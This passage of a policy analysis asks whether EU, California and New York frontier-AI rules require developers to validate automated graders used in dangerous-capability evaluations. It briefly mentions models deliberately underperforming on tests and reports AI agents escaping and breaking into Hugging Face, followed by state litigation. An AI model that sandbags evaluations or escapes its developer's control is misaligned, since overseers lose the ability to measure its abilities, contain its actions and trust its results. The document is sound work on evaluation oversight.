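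Measure 3.2 provides a separate argument because it requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best method, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend an unchecked grader just by saying that its competitors don't check theirs. If it relies on a particular method as state of the art, Measure 10.1 also requires it to keep track of its reasons and give them to the AI Office on request.

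Frontier developers can easily afford to check their graders, since academics with far smaller budgets do so. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the Code's four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Where a benchmark had no fixed answer key, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna each scored the responses. Two people then scored a random sample without seeing the graders' scores. The graders agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.82.

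That check has limits, because kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. Claude also refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, which left fewer to compare. A developer testing for weapons knowledge could easily have the same problem, and an accuracy figure that excludes the responses a grader refused to score may exclude the most dangerous ones.

Finally, recital (i) calls for a purposive reading of the whole chapter, focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A reading that let a developer release a model based on an uncorrected 34 would serve that purpose badly.

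### The argument that they don't have to

A developer's lawyer would first point to the glossary's wording that internal validity "may be shown by, e.g." the listed techniques. Unlike the list in Measure 7.3, this one doesn't set a minimum, so a signatory can presumably choose some techniques and leave out others. "Particularly" may also refer to something other than AI graders, such as errors in an old answer key.

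The chapter's treatment of elicitation is a better argument for the narrow reading. The drafters were clearly worried about scores that are too low. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk of weak elicitation and of models deliberately underperforming, and to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. No comparable requirement covers grading, although a harsh grader also makes the score too low. The drafters did have scoring in mind when they wrote Measure 7.3, which requires a description of how the developer scored each evaluation, but they didn't add a duty to show that the scoring was accurate.

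One can answer that Measure 7.3 is about reporting and that quality requirements belong in Appendix 3, where the general standard of accuracy already covers scoring. Elicitation arguably needed its own rules because a general demand for accuracy doesn't settle choices such as how skilled an attacker to imitate. This seems right, but it is an inference about the drafters' reasons.

Another objection is that the broad reading demands too much. Taken literally, "as accurate as scientifically possible" would require a developer to have a panel of experts mark every answer to every test, and no grader would ever be good enough. The chapter's principle of proportionality rules this out because it ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk.

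Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that, under EU law, a required evaluation must be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative. Its burden, which includes human time and depends on the provider's size, must also not clearly outweigh the value of the information. A suitable evaluation must be rigorous, which they take to mean valid, reliable and in line with technical standards. Several of them work at the AI Office or the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though they wrote in a personal capacity. One of them, Friederike Grosse-Holz, also co-wrote the UK institute's account of how it checks its graders.

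They don't discuss automated grading, but their test applies easily to it. If a model scores 5 against a threshold of 35, a small check of the grader would be enough. If it scores 34, an expert check could change the decision, and marking 200 answers would cost very little for a company with revenue in the billions.

### The exemption for lighter tests

Between full risk assessments, signatories run what the chapter calls lighter-touch evaluations at set points in a model's lifecycle, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute. Under Measure 1.2, these evaluations "need not adhere to Appendix 3", and the measure's example is "automated evaluations". This could be read as exempting automated grading from that appendix's quality standards altogether.

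The exemption depends on when and why the developer runs the test. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full assessment, and Appendix 3 applies to the evaluations in that assessment even if software grades every answer. Appendix 3 probably also covers the lightweight benchmarks that a signatory uses to claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one, because the chapter requires the signatory to run those under Measure 3.2.

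Even so, the exempt tests matter because their results help the developer decide whether to test further. Mougan and colleagues recommend this kind of screening and link it to the same measure. They argue that a model that clearly fails a simple, cheap test is unlikely to succeed at the real task, so the developer can stop there. That reasoning assumes that the grader did not mark a successful attempt as a failure.

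The harm a poor grader does at this stage depends on where the developer sets the trigger for further testing. The grader in the worked example inflates low pass rates, so with a trigger of 15% it would tend to err on the safe side by causing unnecessary tests. With a trigger of 35%, a model with a true pass rate of 40% would score too low to trigger further tests. If a developer uses a model only in-house, these exempt tests may be the only ones it runs, because the Code ties the full assessment mainly to market release.

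### What the listed techniques would catch

Suppose the developer takes the narrow reading and picks a few techniques from the glossary's list. Some would have no effect on the error in the worked example:

| Technique in the glossary | Would it expose the error in the score of 34? |
|---|---|
| Large samples and tests of statistical significance | No |
| Keeping test questions out of the training data | No |
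| Running the test again under different conditions | Only if the developer also changes the grader |
| Inspecting outputs in detail | Yes, if an expert reads answers that the grader failed |
| Blinding | No, unless the grader is biased against this particular model |
| Reporting agreement between annotators | Partly, if the developer compares the grader with experts |

A larger sample can make the result more misleading. With 100 answers and a pass rate of 34%, the 95% confidence interval for sampling error runs from about 25% to 44%, which includes the true figure of 40%. With 1,000 answers and the same pass rate, the interval runs from about 31% to 37%. It then excludes the true figure, although the developer would have a more precise estimate and a better claim to statistical rigour.

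Under the broad reading, the developer would have to compare the grader with experts or do something equally effective. It could then correct the score to 40, and it would find it hard to leave the error rates out of the Model Report. The duty to disclose accuracy (level 5) therefore depends on both reading Appendix 3 as requiring the developer to measure it and reading Measure 7.3 as requiring the developer to report it.

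The broad reading wouldn't correct every grading error. A developer whose experts wrongly rejected some sound answers would still comply with the Code if no available expert could recognise the mistakes, because the Code requires only what is scientifically possible. As models overtake the experts, the Code will require less accurate grading even if its wording stays the same.

### Why five samples aren't enough

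The AI Office receives at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. These could reveal a bad grader even without a separate duty to check it, but five samples are too few to estimate its error rate precisely. In the worked example, five samples have a 36% chance of missing all 18 wrong verdicts (82/100 × 81/99 × 80/98 × 79/97 × 78/96) and a 64% chance of including at least one. If the AI Office's experts found one wrong verdict among the five, the 95% confidence interval for the grader's error rate would run from about 4% to 62%. If they found none, the rate could still be as high as 43%. A much better grader, wrong on only five answers in 100, would also produce at least one error in the sample 23% of the time.

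Pooling the samples would work better. If the developer used the same grader in 20 evaluations, the AI Office would have 100 samples, and 18 errors among them would put the error rate between about 12% and 27%. But this rate would be an average over tests on which the grader may perform very differently, and it would combine undeserved passes with undeserved fails, which shift the score in opposite directions.

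The AI Office would also need the grader's verdicts, which the clause doesn't mention. A verdict is arguably an output of the evaluation, if not of the model, but a developer could reasonably leave the verdicts out until the AI Office asked for them.

### Expert teams and outside evaluators

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A biologist on the team could mark a sample of answers to check the automated grader. The developer must also provide enough staff and time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. A proper check would fit within that period, since an expert who spent 15 minutes on each answer could mark 200 in 50 hours.

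The appendix also requires enough engineering support to inspect results for software bugs and refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The grading problem is very similar, since the grader lowered the estimate by failing twelve good answers. But an engineer who looked only for bugs and refusals would miss these errors, because each would look like an ordinary wrong answer. The appendix therefore requires the developer to have people who could check the grader, but does not require them to check it.

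Appendix 3.5 adds independent external evaluators, who must also meet the standards of Appendix 3. They test the model, but the appendix doesn't require them to review the developer's own scoring. If an outside team measured the same skill and got a much higher score, that would be a useful warning that the developer's score may be too low. A team that used the same popular grader might repeat the error, however. The developer must give outside evaluators the information they need, which can include test sets and past results, so a team would have some basis for requesting the developer's answers to regrade them. A signatory that finds no qualified evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

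### Where the wording came from

The Code's three kinds of rigour closely match a proposal made during its drafting. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper written partly for the chairs of the drafting groups, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) recommended internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (how easily other organisations can run a test). They defined internal validity as how far results "represent the truth in the evaluation setting" and are not due to flaws of method, and they named measurement error as one reason evaluations often lack it. A grader's mistakes are measurement error, so this background favours the broad reading.

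Earlier drafts of the Code listed good practices on sample sizes, statistical power, confounding variables and leaked test questions, but not labelling. The final Code drops portability and adds labelling bias and agreement between annotators. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published between those drafts and the final Code, compiles practices for the three remaining qualities and is partly meant for providers covered by the AI Act.

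Paskov and colleagues had also wanted a standing group of independent researchers, perhaps within the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, to keep evaluation standards up to date. The final safety chapter doesn't create such a group, which could by now have settled how to check an automated grader.

The main text of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) is less specific than the final appendix. Commitment II.4 requires signatories to promise "a rigorous analysis" of systemic risks and the use of "state-of-the-art model evaluations", but leaves the details to measures in separate documents. The draft has no key performance indicators, such as a minimum accuracy for graders, and says that none should be expected in the final version. The drafters expected the Code to serve as a bridge until the EU adopts a harmonised standard,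 which could set a minimum accuracy.

The comments on the draft about evaluation quality concerned who should do the testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, opposed mandatory external assessment. It argued that evaluation science was immature, few outside experts were available, and criteria for judging the validity of their tests were still being developed. It also objected to fixed qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a doctorate.

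Industry got only part of what it asked for. The final text still requires external evaluation, with exceptions, but it calls the qualifications "indicative" and accepts three years of relevant work in place of a doctorate. The submission doesn't mention graders. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society group, complained that the draft was moving away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights. These comments help little in deciding between the two readings.

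### Guidance since the Code

Later guidance may matter more than the drafting history, because signatories have to keep up with the state of the art as it changes. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government bodies that test AI, which includes the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper advises evaluators to validate AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important procedural changes when moving from human to automated grading. It also recommends checking graders for bias, considering several graders or marking schemes, and logging the grader's work as well as the tested model's.

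The UK AI Security Institute describes a more advanced method, a statistical model that can isolate how much a score depends on whether a person or an AI graded it. If the network treats a basic comparison with human judgement as good practice, a developer that skips it will struggle to claim that its evaluations are at the forefront of research.

The developer could point out that the network's advice isn't binding and that it addresses outside evaluators who use existing tests. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that the advice doesn't cover expert capability assessments or tests of AI agents, two categories that include many dangerous-capability evaluations. The network does cite Appendix 3 of the Code, but in a footnote about whether a test measures the right thing, not in its advice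 on graders.

A grader that needs checking on ordinary questions needs it at least as much on questions about toxins, so the exclusion of expert assessments is a weak excuse for not checking. The network also sets no sample size or minimum accuracy, which is a more practical problem. A developer could follow the advice with a check that included only 20 truly passing answers, which in the worked example was too few to show whether the model was above or below the threshold.

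## California's SB 53: summaries of risk assessments

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them decide how to test, how to grade and how much of this to describe. It has no equivalent of the EU Code's quality standards for evaluations. Using a bad grader could still breach a developer's general duties to follow its own published framework and not to mislead people about catastrophic risk.

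### What a developer must publish

All the duties to report on testing are in one provision, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces in full. Subdivision (a) requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The subjects most relevant to testing are how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties to assess risk, and incorporates standards and industry best practice, which could include standards on grading.

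The word "approaches" requires little detail. The hypothetical developer could describe its approach without mentioning the grader, by writing that it sets a threshold for each hazardous skill, tests its models with questions written by experts, and considers stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold.

Subdivision (c) requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to meet the requirements of its framework. The subdivision doesn't mention test questions, elicitation or scoring. It may not require the score, since "the model was below our threshold" is arguably a summary of the result. The developer has to reach level 2 on the disclosure scale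 at most.

A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to report on testing. Its transparency report covers seven basic facts, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports.

A developer can put all of this in a system card. Subdivision (c)(4) encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, so a developer can leave out its grader's error rates and still comply.

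California's approach has one clear advantage over the EU's in that anyone can read a transparency report, whereas the Model Report goes to the AI Office in confidence. Outside researchers can compare several developers' transparency reports and ask about what is missing, although the developers don't have to answer.

### Internal models and redactions

The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, which doesn't include giving it to an outside evaluator. For in-house use, subdivision (d) requires a large developer to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the Act, the office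 must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Act doesn't expressly entitle the office to see the tests behind a summary, so its staff might read that a model scored 34 but be unable to find out who or what scored it.

Subdivision (f) lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

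These rules apply only to information that was originally in the document. If a developer wrote a paragraph on its grader's accuracy and then redacted it, readers would know that something was missing, and the state could later demand the original. A developer that never wrote the paragraph would have nothing to explain or keep. The section also contains no general duty to retain the model's answers or the grader's grades, which anyone would need to grade the test again.

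### How the bill lost its detail

An earlier version of the bill, dated 8 July 2025, required a published protocol with much more about testing, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a bill close to the one that became law.

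| Subject | July 2025 text | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Testing procedures, "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" setting and assessing thresholds |
| Reproducibility | How far outsiders can reproduce the assessments | Nothing |
| Results | The results of any risk assessment | A summary |
| Outside evaluators | Their results, access and independence, and any limits on what they can disclose | The extent of their involvement |
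| Limitations of the assessments | Required if deployment would pose a catastrophic risk | Nothing |
| Risk from internal use | Assessments published online | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless made in good faith and reasonable |

The changes were made between the July hearing and the amended text of 5 September. The committee's September analysis says they were made "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include simpler disclosure requirements, the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030, and the good-faith exception. It doesn't mention the reproducibility clause, so it gives no specific reason why that clause was dropped.

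The opposition's letter gives a better idea of the motive. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, for reducing the detail required in frameworks and for switching to summaries in transparency reports. They were still worried about trade secrets and security, and cited advice from the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. The group had recommended care in disclosing details of specific vulnerabilities. That advice is sensible for flaws an attacker could exploit, but it has little bearing on whether to disclose a grader's accuracy.

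Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter, the company praised disclosure requirements as an alternative to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that developers might otherwise be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

The July text would have helped readers assess the score of 34, but less than the table might suggest. A detailed description of testing procedures would probably have revealed that an AI model did the grading (level 3), and perhaps which model (level 4). The reproducibility clause required developers only to describe how reproducible their assessments were, so the developer could have answered "not at all, because the questions are hazardous". The clause on limitations wouldn't have applied, because it covered only models whose deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, and the grading error had led the developer to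 believe that its model was below that threshold.

### The aim of standardized reporting

The legislature called for more in its findings than SB 53 requires. Finding (l) states that not all developers' reporting is consistent or sufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. The Act makes reporting mandatory and standardizes the list of topics, but not what developers write under each one. According to the September analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

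This is a problem because, according to the same analysis, model cards vary widely in detail, which can create a false impression that some models are inherently safer than others. Suppose two developers release equally capable models and use the same grader. One has experts check the grader, corrects the score and reports 40. The other skips the check and reports 34. Anyone comparing the reports would think the second model was safer, although the only difference is that its developer was less careful.

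A legislative finding can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but it doesn't create a duty. The Act also doesn't authorise any agency to specify what a summary must contain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that the final version removed the Attorney General's power to make rules and instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Even the original power only covered defining which developers the law applies to.

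### Holding a developer to its own framework

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so any promise it makes there becomes a legal duty. If the hypothetical developer promised in its framework that experts would check every automated grader on at least 200 answers, skipping the check would break the law. California would then have a clearer rule on grader validation than the EU does, but the rule would apply only to that developer because it comes from the developer's voluntary promise.

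This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. They can also withdraw a promise by changing the framework, without anyone's approval. If the change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may attract criticism.

A framework that doesn't mention grading could still matter, depending on how it defines its thresholds. Suppose it requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 35 or more on the developer's test. The model scored 34, so the developer has complied. But if the framework requires them for any model that *can answer* 35% of the questions to an expert standard, the developer has violated it by releasing the model without them, because the model can answer 40%. Developers do draw conclusions about ability as well as scores, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.1.

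An honest mistake might not excuse the developer, because the good-faith exception covers statements, not the duty to comply. The developer would reply that a framework is a set of procedures and that it followed them. The Act's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" supports this, and a court would probably be reluctant to penalise a developer for an ability that its tests hadn't revealed. The case against the developer is much stronger if the framework also promises accurate or rigorous testing, because leaving a grader unchecked would then also be a failure to follow procedure.

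### Is it misleading to report 34?

Subdivision (e) bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they have followed their frameworks. The prohibition isn't limited to transparency reports, so it presumably covers blog posts and interviews too.

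Suppose the developer reports that the model scored 34, below the threshold of 35, and that standard safeguards are therefore enough. The score accurately records what the grader decided, but readers will take it as a measure of the model's ability, which it understates by six points. The error is surely material, because the correct score would have led to stronger safeguards. The grader failed to recognise expert-level answers, so the statement also comes close to the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

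The developer could answer that it never claimed the grader was accurate and that every summary leaves things out. It could add that legislators deliberately removed the duty to describe testing in detail, so a court shouldn't restore it by treating silence as misleading. The drafting history is a good argument against a general duty to disclose graders, but a weaker defence of this statement, because removing a duty to explain a score doesn't permit developers to publish a misleading one.

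The outcome would then depend on the exception for statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that never checked its grader probably believes the score of 34, so it meets the good-faith condition. Whether its statement was reasonable depends on the margin. If the model had scored 5, the grader would have had to wrongly fail 30 of 35 good answers to hide a true score of 35, and few people would think it unreasonable to ignore that possibility. With a score of 34, the grader would have had to wrongly fail only one.

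Reasonableness also depends on what developers could be expected to know. By late 2026, RAND researchers had found that the grades one well-known model gave were off by an average of about a quarter of the scale, and an international network of government testers had advised evaluators to validate AI graders against human judgements. An expert would need about 50 hours to check 200 answers. A developer that relied on a one-point margin without such a check would struggle to call that reasonable, though it would have had a better excuse at the start of the year, when less advice had been published.

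| What the developer knows about the grader | What it publishes | Is this misleading under subdivision (e)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34, with a warning that nobody has checked the grader | Probably not |
| Nothing | 34, below the threshold | Arguably, if relying on the score was unreasonable |
| Nothing | 34, from a grader that "matches expert judgement" | Yes |
| It has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 34, below the threshold | Very likely |
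| It has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 34, with the error rates and a corrected score of 40 | No |

The exception gives developers a reason not to check their graders. A developer that checks and finds the error can no longer publish the 34 without a caveat in good faith, while one that avoids checking can at least argue that it acted in good faith. The July text had no such exception, so not knowing about the error would have helped a developer less.

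If the developer discovers the error two months after release, it has no clear duty to correct its transparency report. The EU Code would require an update if the error materially undermined the case for release, but section 22757.12 has no similar rule. One could argue that leaving the score of 34 online amounts to repeating it, and that the developer can't do this in good faith once it knows the score is wrong. Citing the old score in the next model's system card would be a new statement and easier to challenge.

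The Attorney General would also have to learn that the grader was wrong, which he couldn't do from the report, so his best source would be an employee. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, including a misleading transparency report. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, which according to the September analysis leaves outside testers and auditors uncovered. A biologist hired for a few weeks to mark answers by hand might be the first person to notice that the grader was marking good answers wrong, and would have no protection under SB 53 for reporting it.

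### Penalties and enforcement

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. It also applies to misleading statements, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

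For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $15 million. The trade groups still considered $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

Attorney General Rob Bonta began preparing to enforce California's new AI laws before SB 53 took effect. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff could in principle examine how a developer scores its tests.

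The state's best-known action so far followed one of the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

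The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance for the suit's two claims. Neither claim is under SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and an "unlawful" practice can be a violation of another statute.

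The older laws may suit the facts better. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The models that attacked Hugging Face were also experimental, and experimental models don't need a transparency report until the developer deploys them. The Unfair Competition Law also offers different remedies. The state wants court orders and repayment of profits, as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

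Some of the allegations resemble the two indirect routes to a bad grader. The complaint accuses OpenAI of not following its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 only if those policies were part of the published framework. It also alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about secure and closely monitored testing were misleading. The state could use the same theory against a misleading test score, and SB 53's good-faith exception might not apply, because its text covers only subdivision (e). A developer would no doubt argue that the specific exception should prevail over the general law.

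The case also shows how hard it can be to get testing records from a developer. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri described the company's engagement with Bonta's office as constructive, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major developer had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

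Four nonprofits filed a separate case the same month, also under the Unfair Competition Law. They argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have no reliable way to control their systems. If they are right, better grading wouldn't solve the problem, because the developers would still have no adequate remedy for the dangers their tests revealed.

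### What supporters and critics think of the law

Supporters mostly defend SB 53 as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to build the information infrastructure that later policy will need. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, citing SB 53 alongside laws and bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Both arguments depend on the quality of what developers disclose. If published scores come from graders of unknown accuracy, legislators could collect them for years and still not know which models had crossed a threshold.

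Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for lacking "systematic" verification. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as conceding that it "does a little, not enough".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more positive. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. On how tests are scored, the critics' description is closer to the law's text. The Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, but nobody in government routinely receives the model's answers or the grader's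 instructions and error rates, and a summary of results contains too little evidence to verify them.

Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make in implementing the law. More detail could help. If a framework had to explain how the developer scores its tests, readers would learn about the grader, and the developer's duty to comply with its framework would make that explanation binding. But no agency can write rules on the subject, so California would have to rely on persuasion, lawsuits over frameworks too vague to comply with the law, or a new statute.

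The report's contributors have close ties to SB 53 and to the companies it covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose recommendations the law implements, and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the writers, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries.

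## New York's RAISE Act: the version passed in 2025 and the version in force from 2027

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which went further than California by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, omits this requirement.

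### The duty to keep replicable records

The 2025 text contained two provisions on testing, both reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Section 1420(12)(c) required a large developer's safety and security protocol to "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and show the Attorney General a nearly complete copy on request.

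Section 1421(1)(d) matters more for grading. Before deploying a model, the developer had to record information on the tests and results it relied on, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. But the developer only had to record the information "as and when reasonably possible", which left some room for excuses.

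This clause almost certainly came from SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Its section 22603(b)(2), as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), imposes the same duty in nearly the same words, including "as and when reasonably possible" and the extra five years. New York made the clause a little broader by applying it to any assessment that the Act or the developer's own protocol required, rather than only to the assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm.

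New York didn't copy SB 1047's annual independent audit with access to unredacted material, which would have given someone a reason to read the records. The signed text of RAISE contains no annual audit, although JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) both describe one.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi expected that bill to let outsiders examine and replicate developers' test results. Neither bill required developers to allow this. A developer could comply with the clause by keeping the records in its own files. New York's Attorney General had a right of access only to the protocol, so the office would probably have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to get the test records.

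### Why the records would have covered the grader

Neither bill mentions graders, but nobody can repeat a test without knowing how to score it. The RAND study found that the choice of grader alone can change a score considerably. To reproduce the hypothetical developer's score of 34, an outsider would need the grader's name and version, the grading prompt and the marking scheme. They would also need to know how the developer combined the verdicts, because grading each answer once is a different procedure from taking the median of several grades.

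The clause covers test results as well as tests, and a test has no result until someone or something grades the answers. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that the "testing procedure" ends when the model has answered and that scoring is a separate step. Under the clause, records are detailed enough if another team can run the test from them, a standard that is easier to apply than a general demand for detail.

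The clause would not have required the developer to measure its grader's accuracy, because a second team can repeat a procedure without knowing how often the grader is wrong. But if the developer had used an expert check to correct the score from 34 to 40, that check would have been part of the procedure and would have belonged in the records.

The records would still have let the state discover the error. Biologists working for the Attorney General could have put the 100 questions to the model again, run the same grader and marked the new answers by hand. They would have found roughly twelve good answers that the grader had failed and six bad ones that it had passed. That imbalance wouldn't be conclusive, because a grader equally likely to err in either direction would split 18 errors at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. But they could have gathered more evidence by collecting several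 answers to each question, for a few hundred in total.

If the developer used another company's model as a grader and that company later withdrew it, nobody could repeat the procedure described in the records. The original answers and verdicts would then be the best evidence, but the clause doesn't clearly require the developer to keep them.

The 2025 text also made grading errors more serious, because it prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer knew. A true score of 40 wouldn't prove that the risk was unreasonable, but the state could have argued that the developer had used a wrong score to justify release. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

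### What the 2026 amendment changed

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes such an agreement as a condition of Governor Hochul's approval. The amendment, Senate bill S8828, repeals the whole 2025 article and replaces it with one that mostly uses the wording of California's law.

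| Subject | Text signed in December 2025 | Text in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public description of testing | The testing procedure, "in detail" | How the developer "handles" setting and assessing thresholds, "in detail" |
| Test records | Detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure | No duty |
| Results | Kept in the developer's records | Published in summary |
| Redactions | No explanation needed | The developer must explain them and keep the original for five years |
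| Misleading statements | Prohibited if the developer knows; omissions count too | Prohibited, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

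The 2025 text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law, so the duty to keep replicable records may have formally applied for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment.

The amendment also changed the meaning of "deploy". In the 2025 text, the word included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A company that used its strongest model only in-house, for ordinary work, would therefore have needed records detailed enough for its tests to be replicated. Under the amended act, it must give the state only confidential summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, as in California.

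Some of the changes give readers more information. The 2025 text did not require developers to publish their test results, so the public could have read a detailed description of the testing procedure without learning the results. It also let developers redact trade secrets, which it defined to include methods, procedures and code. A grading prompt could easily fit that definition. Under the new text, a developer can still redact its prompt but must explain the redaction, as in California.

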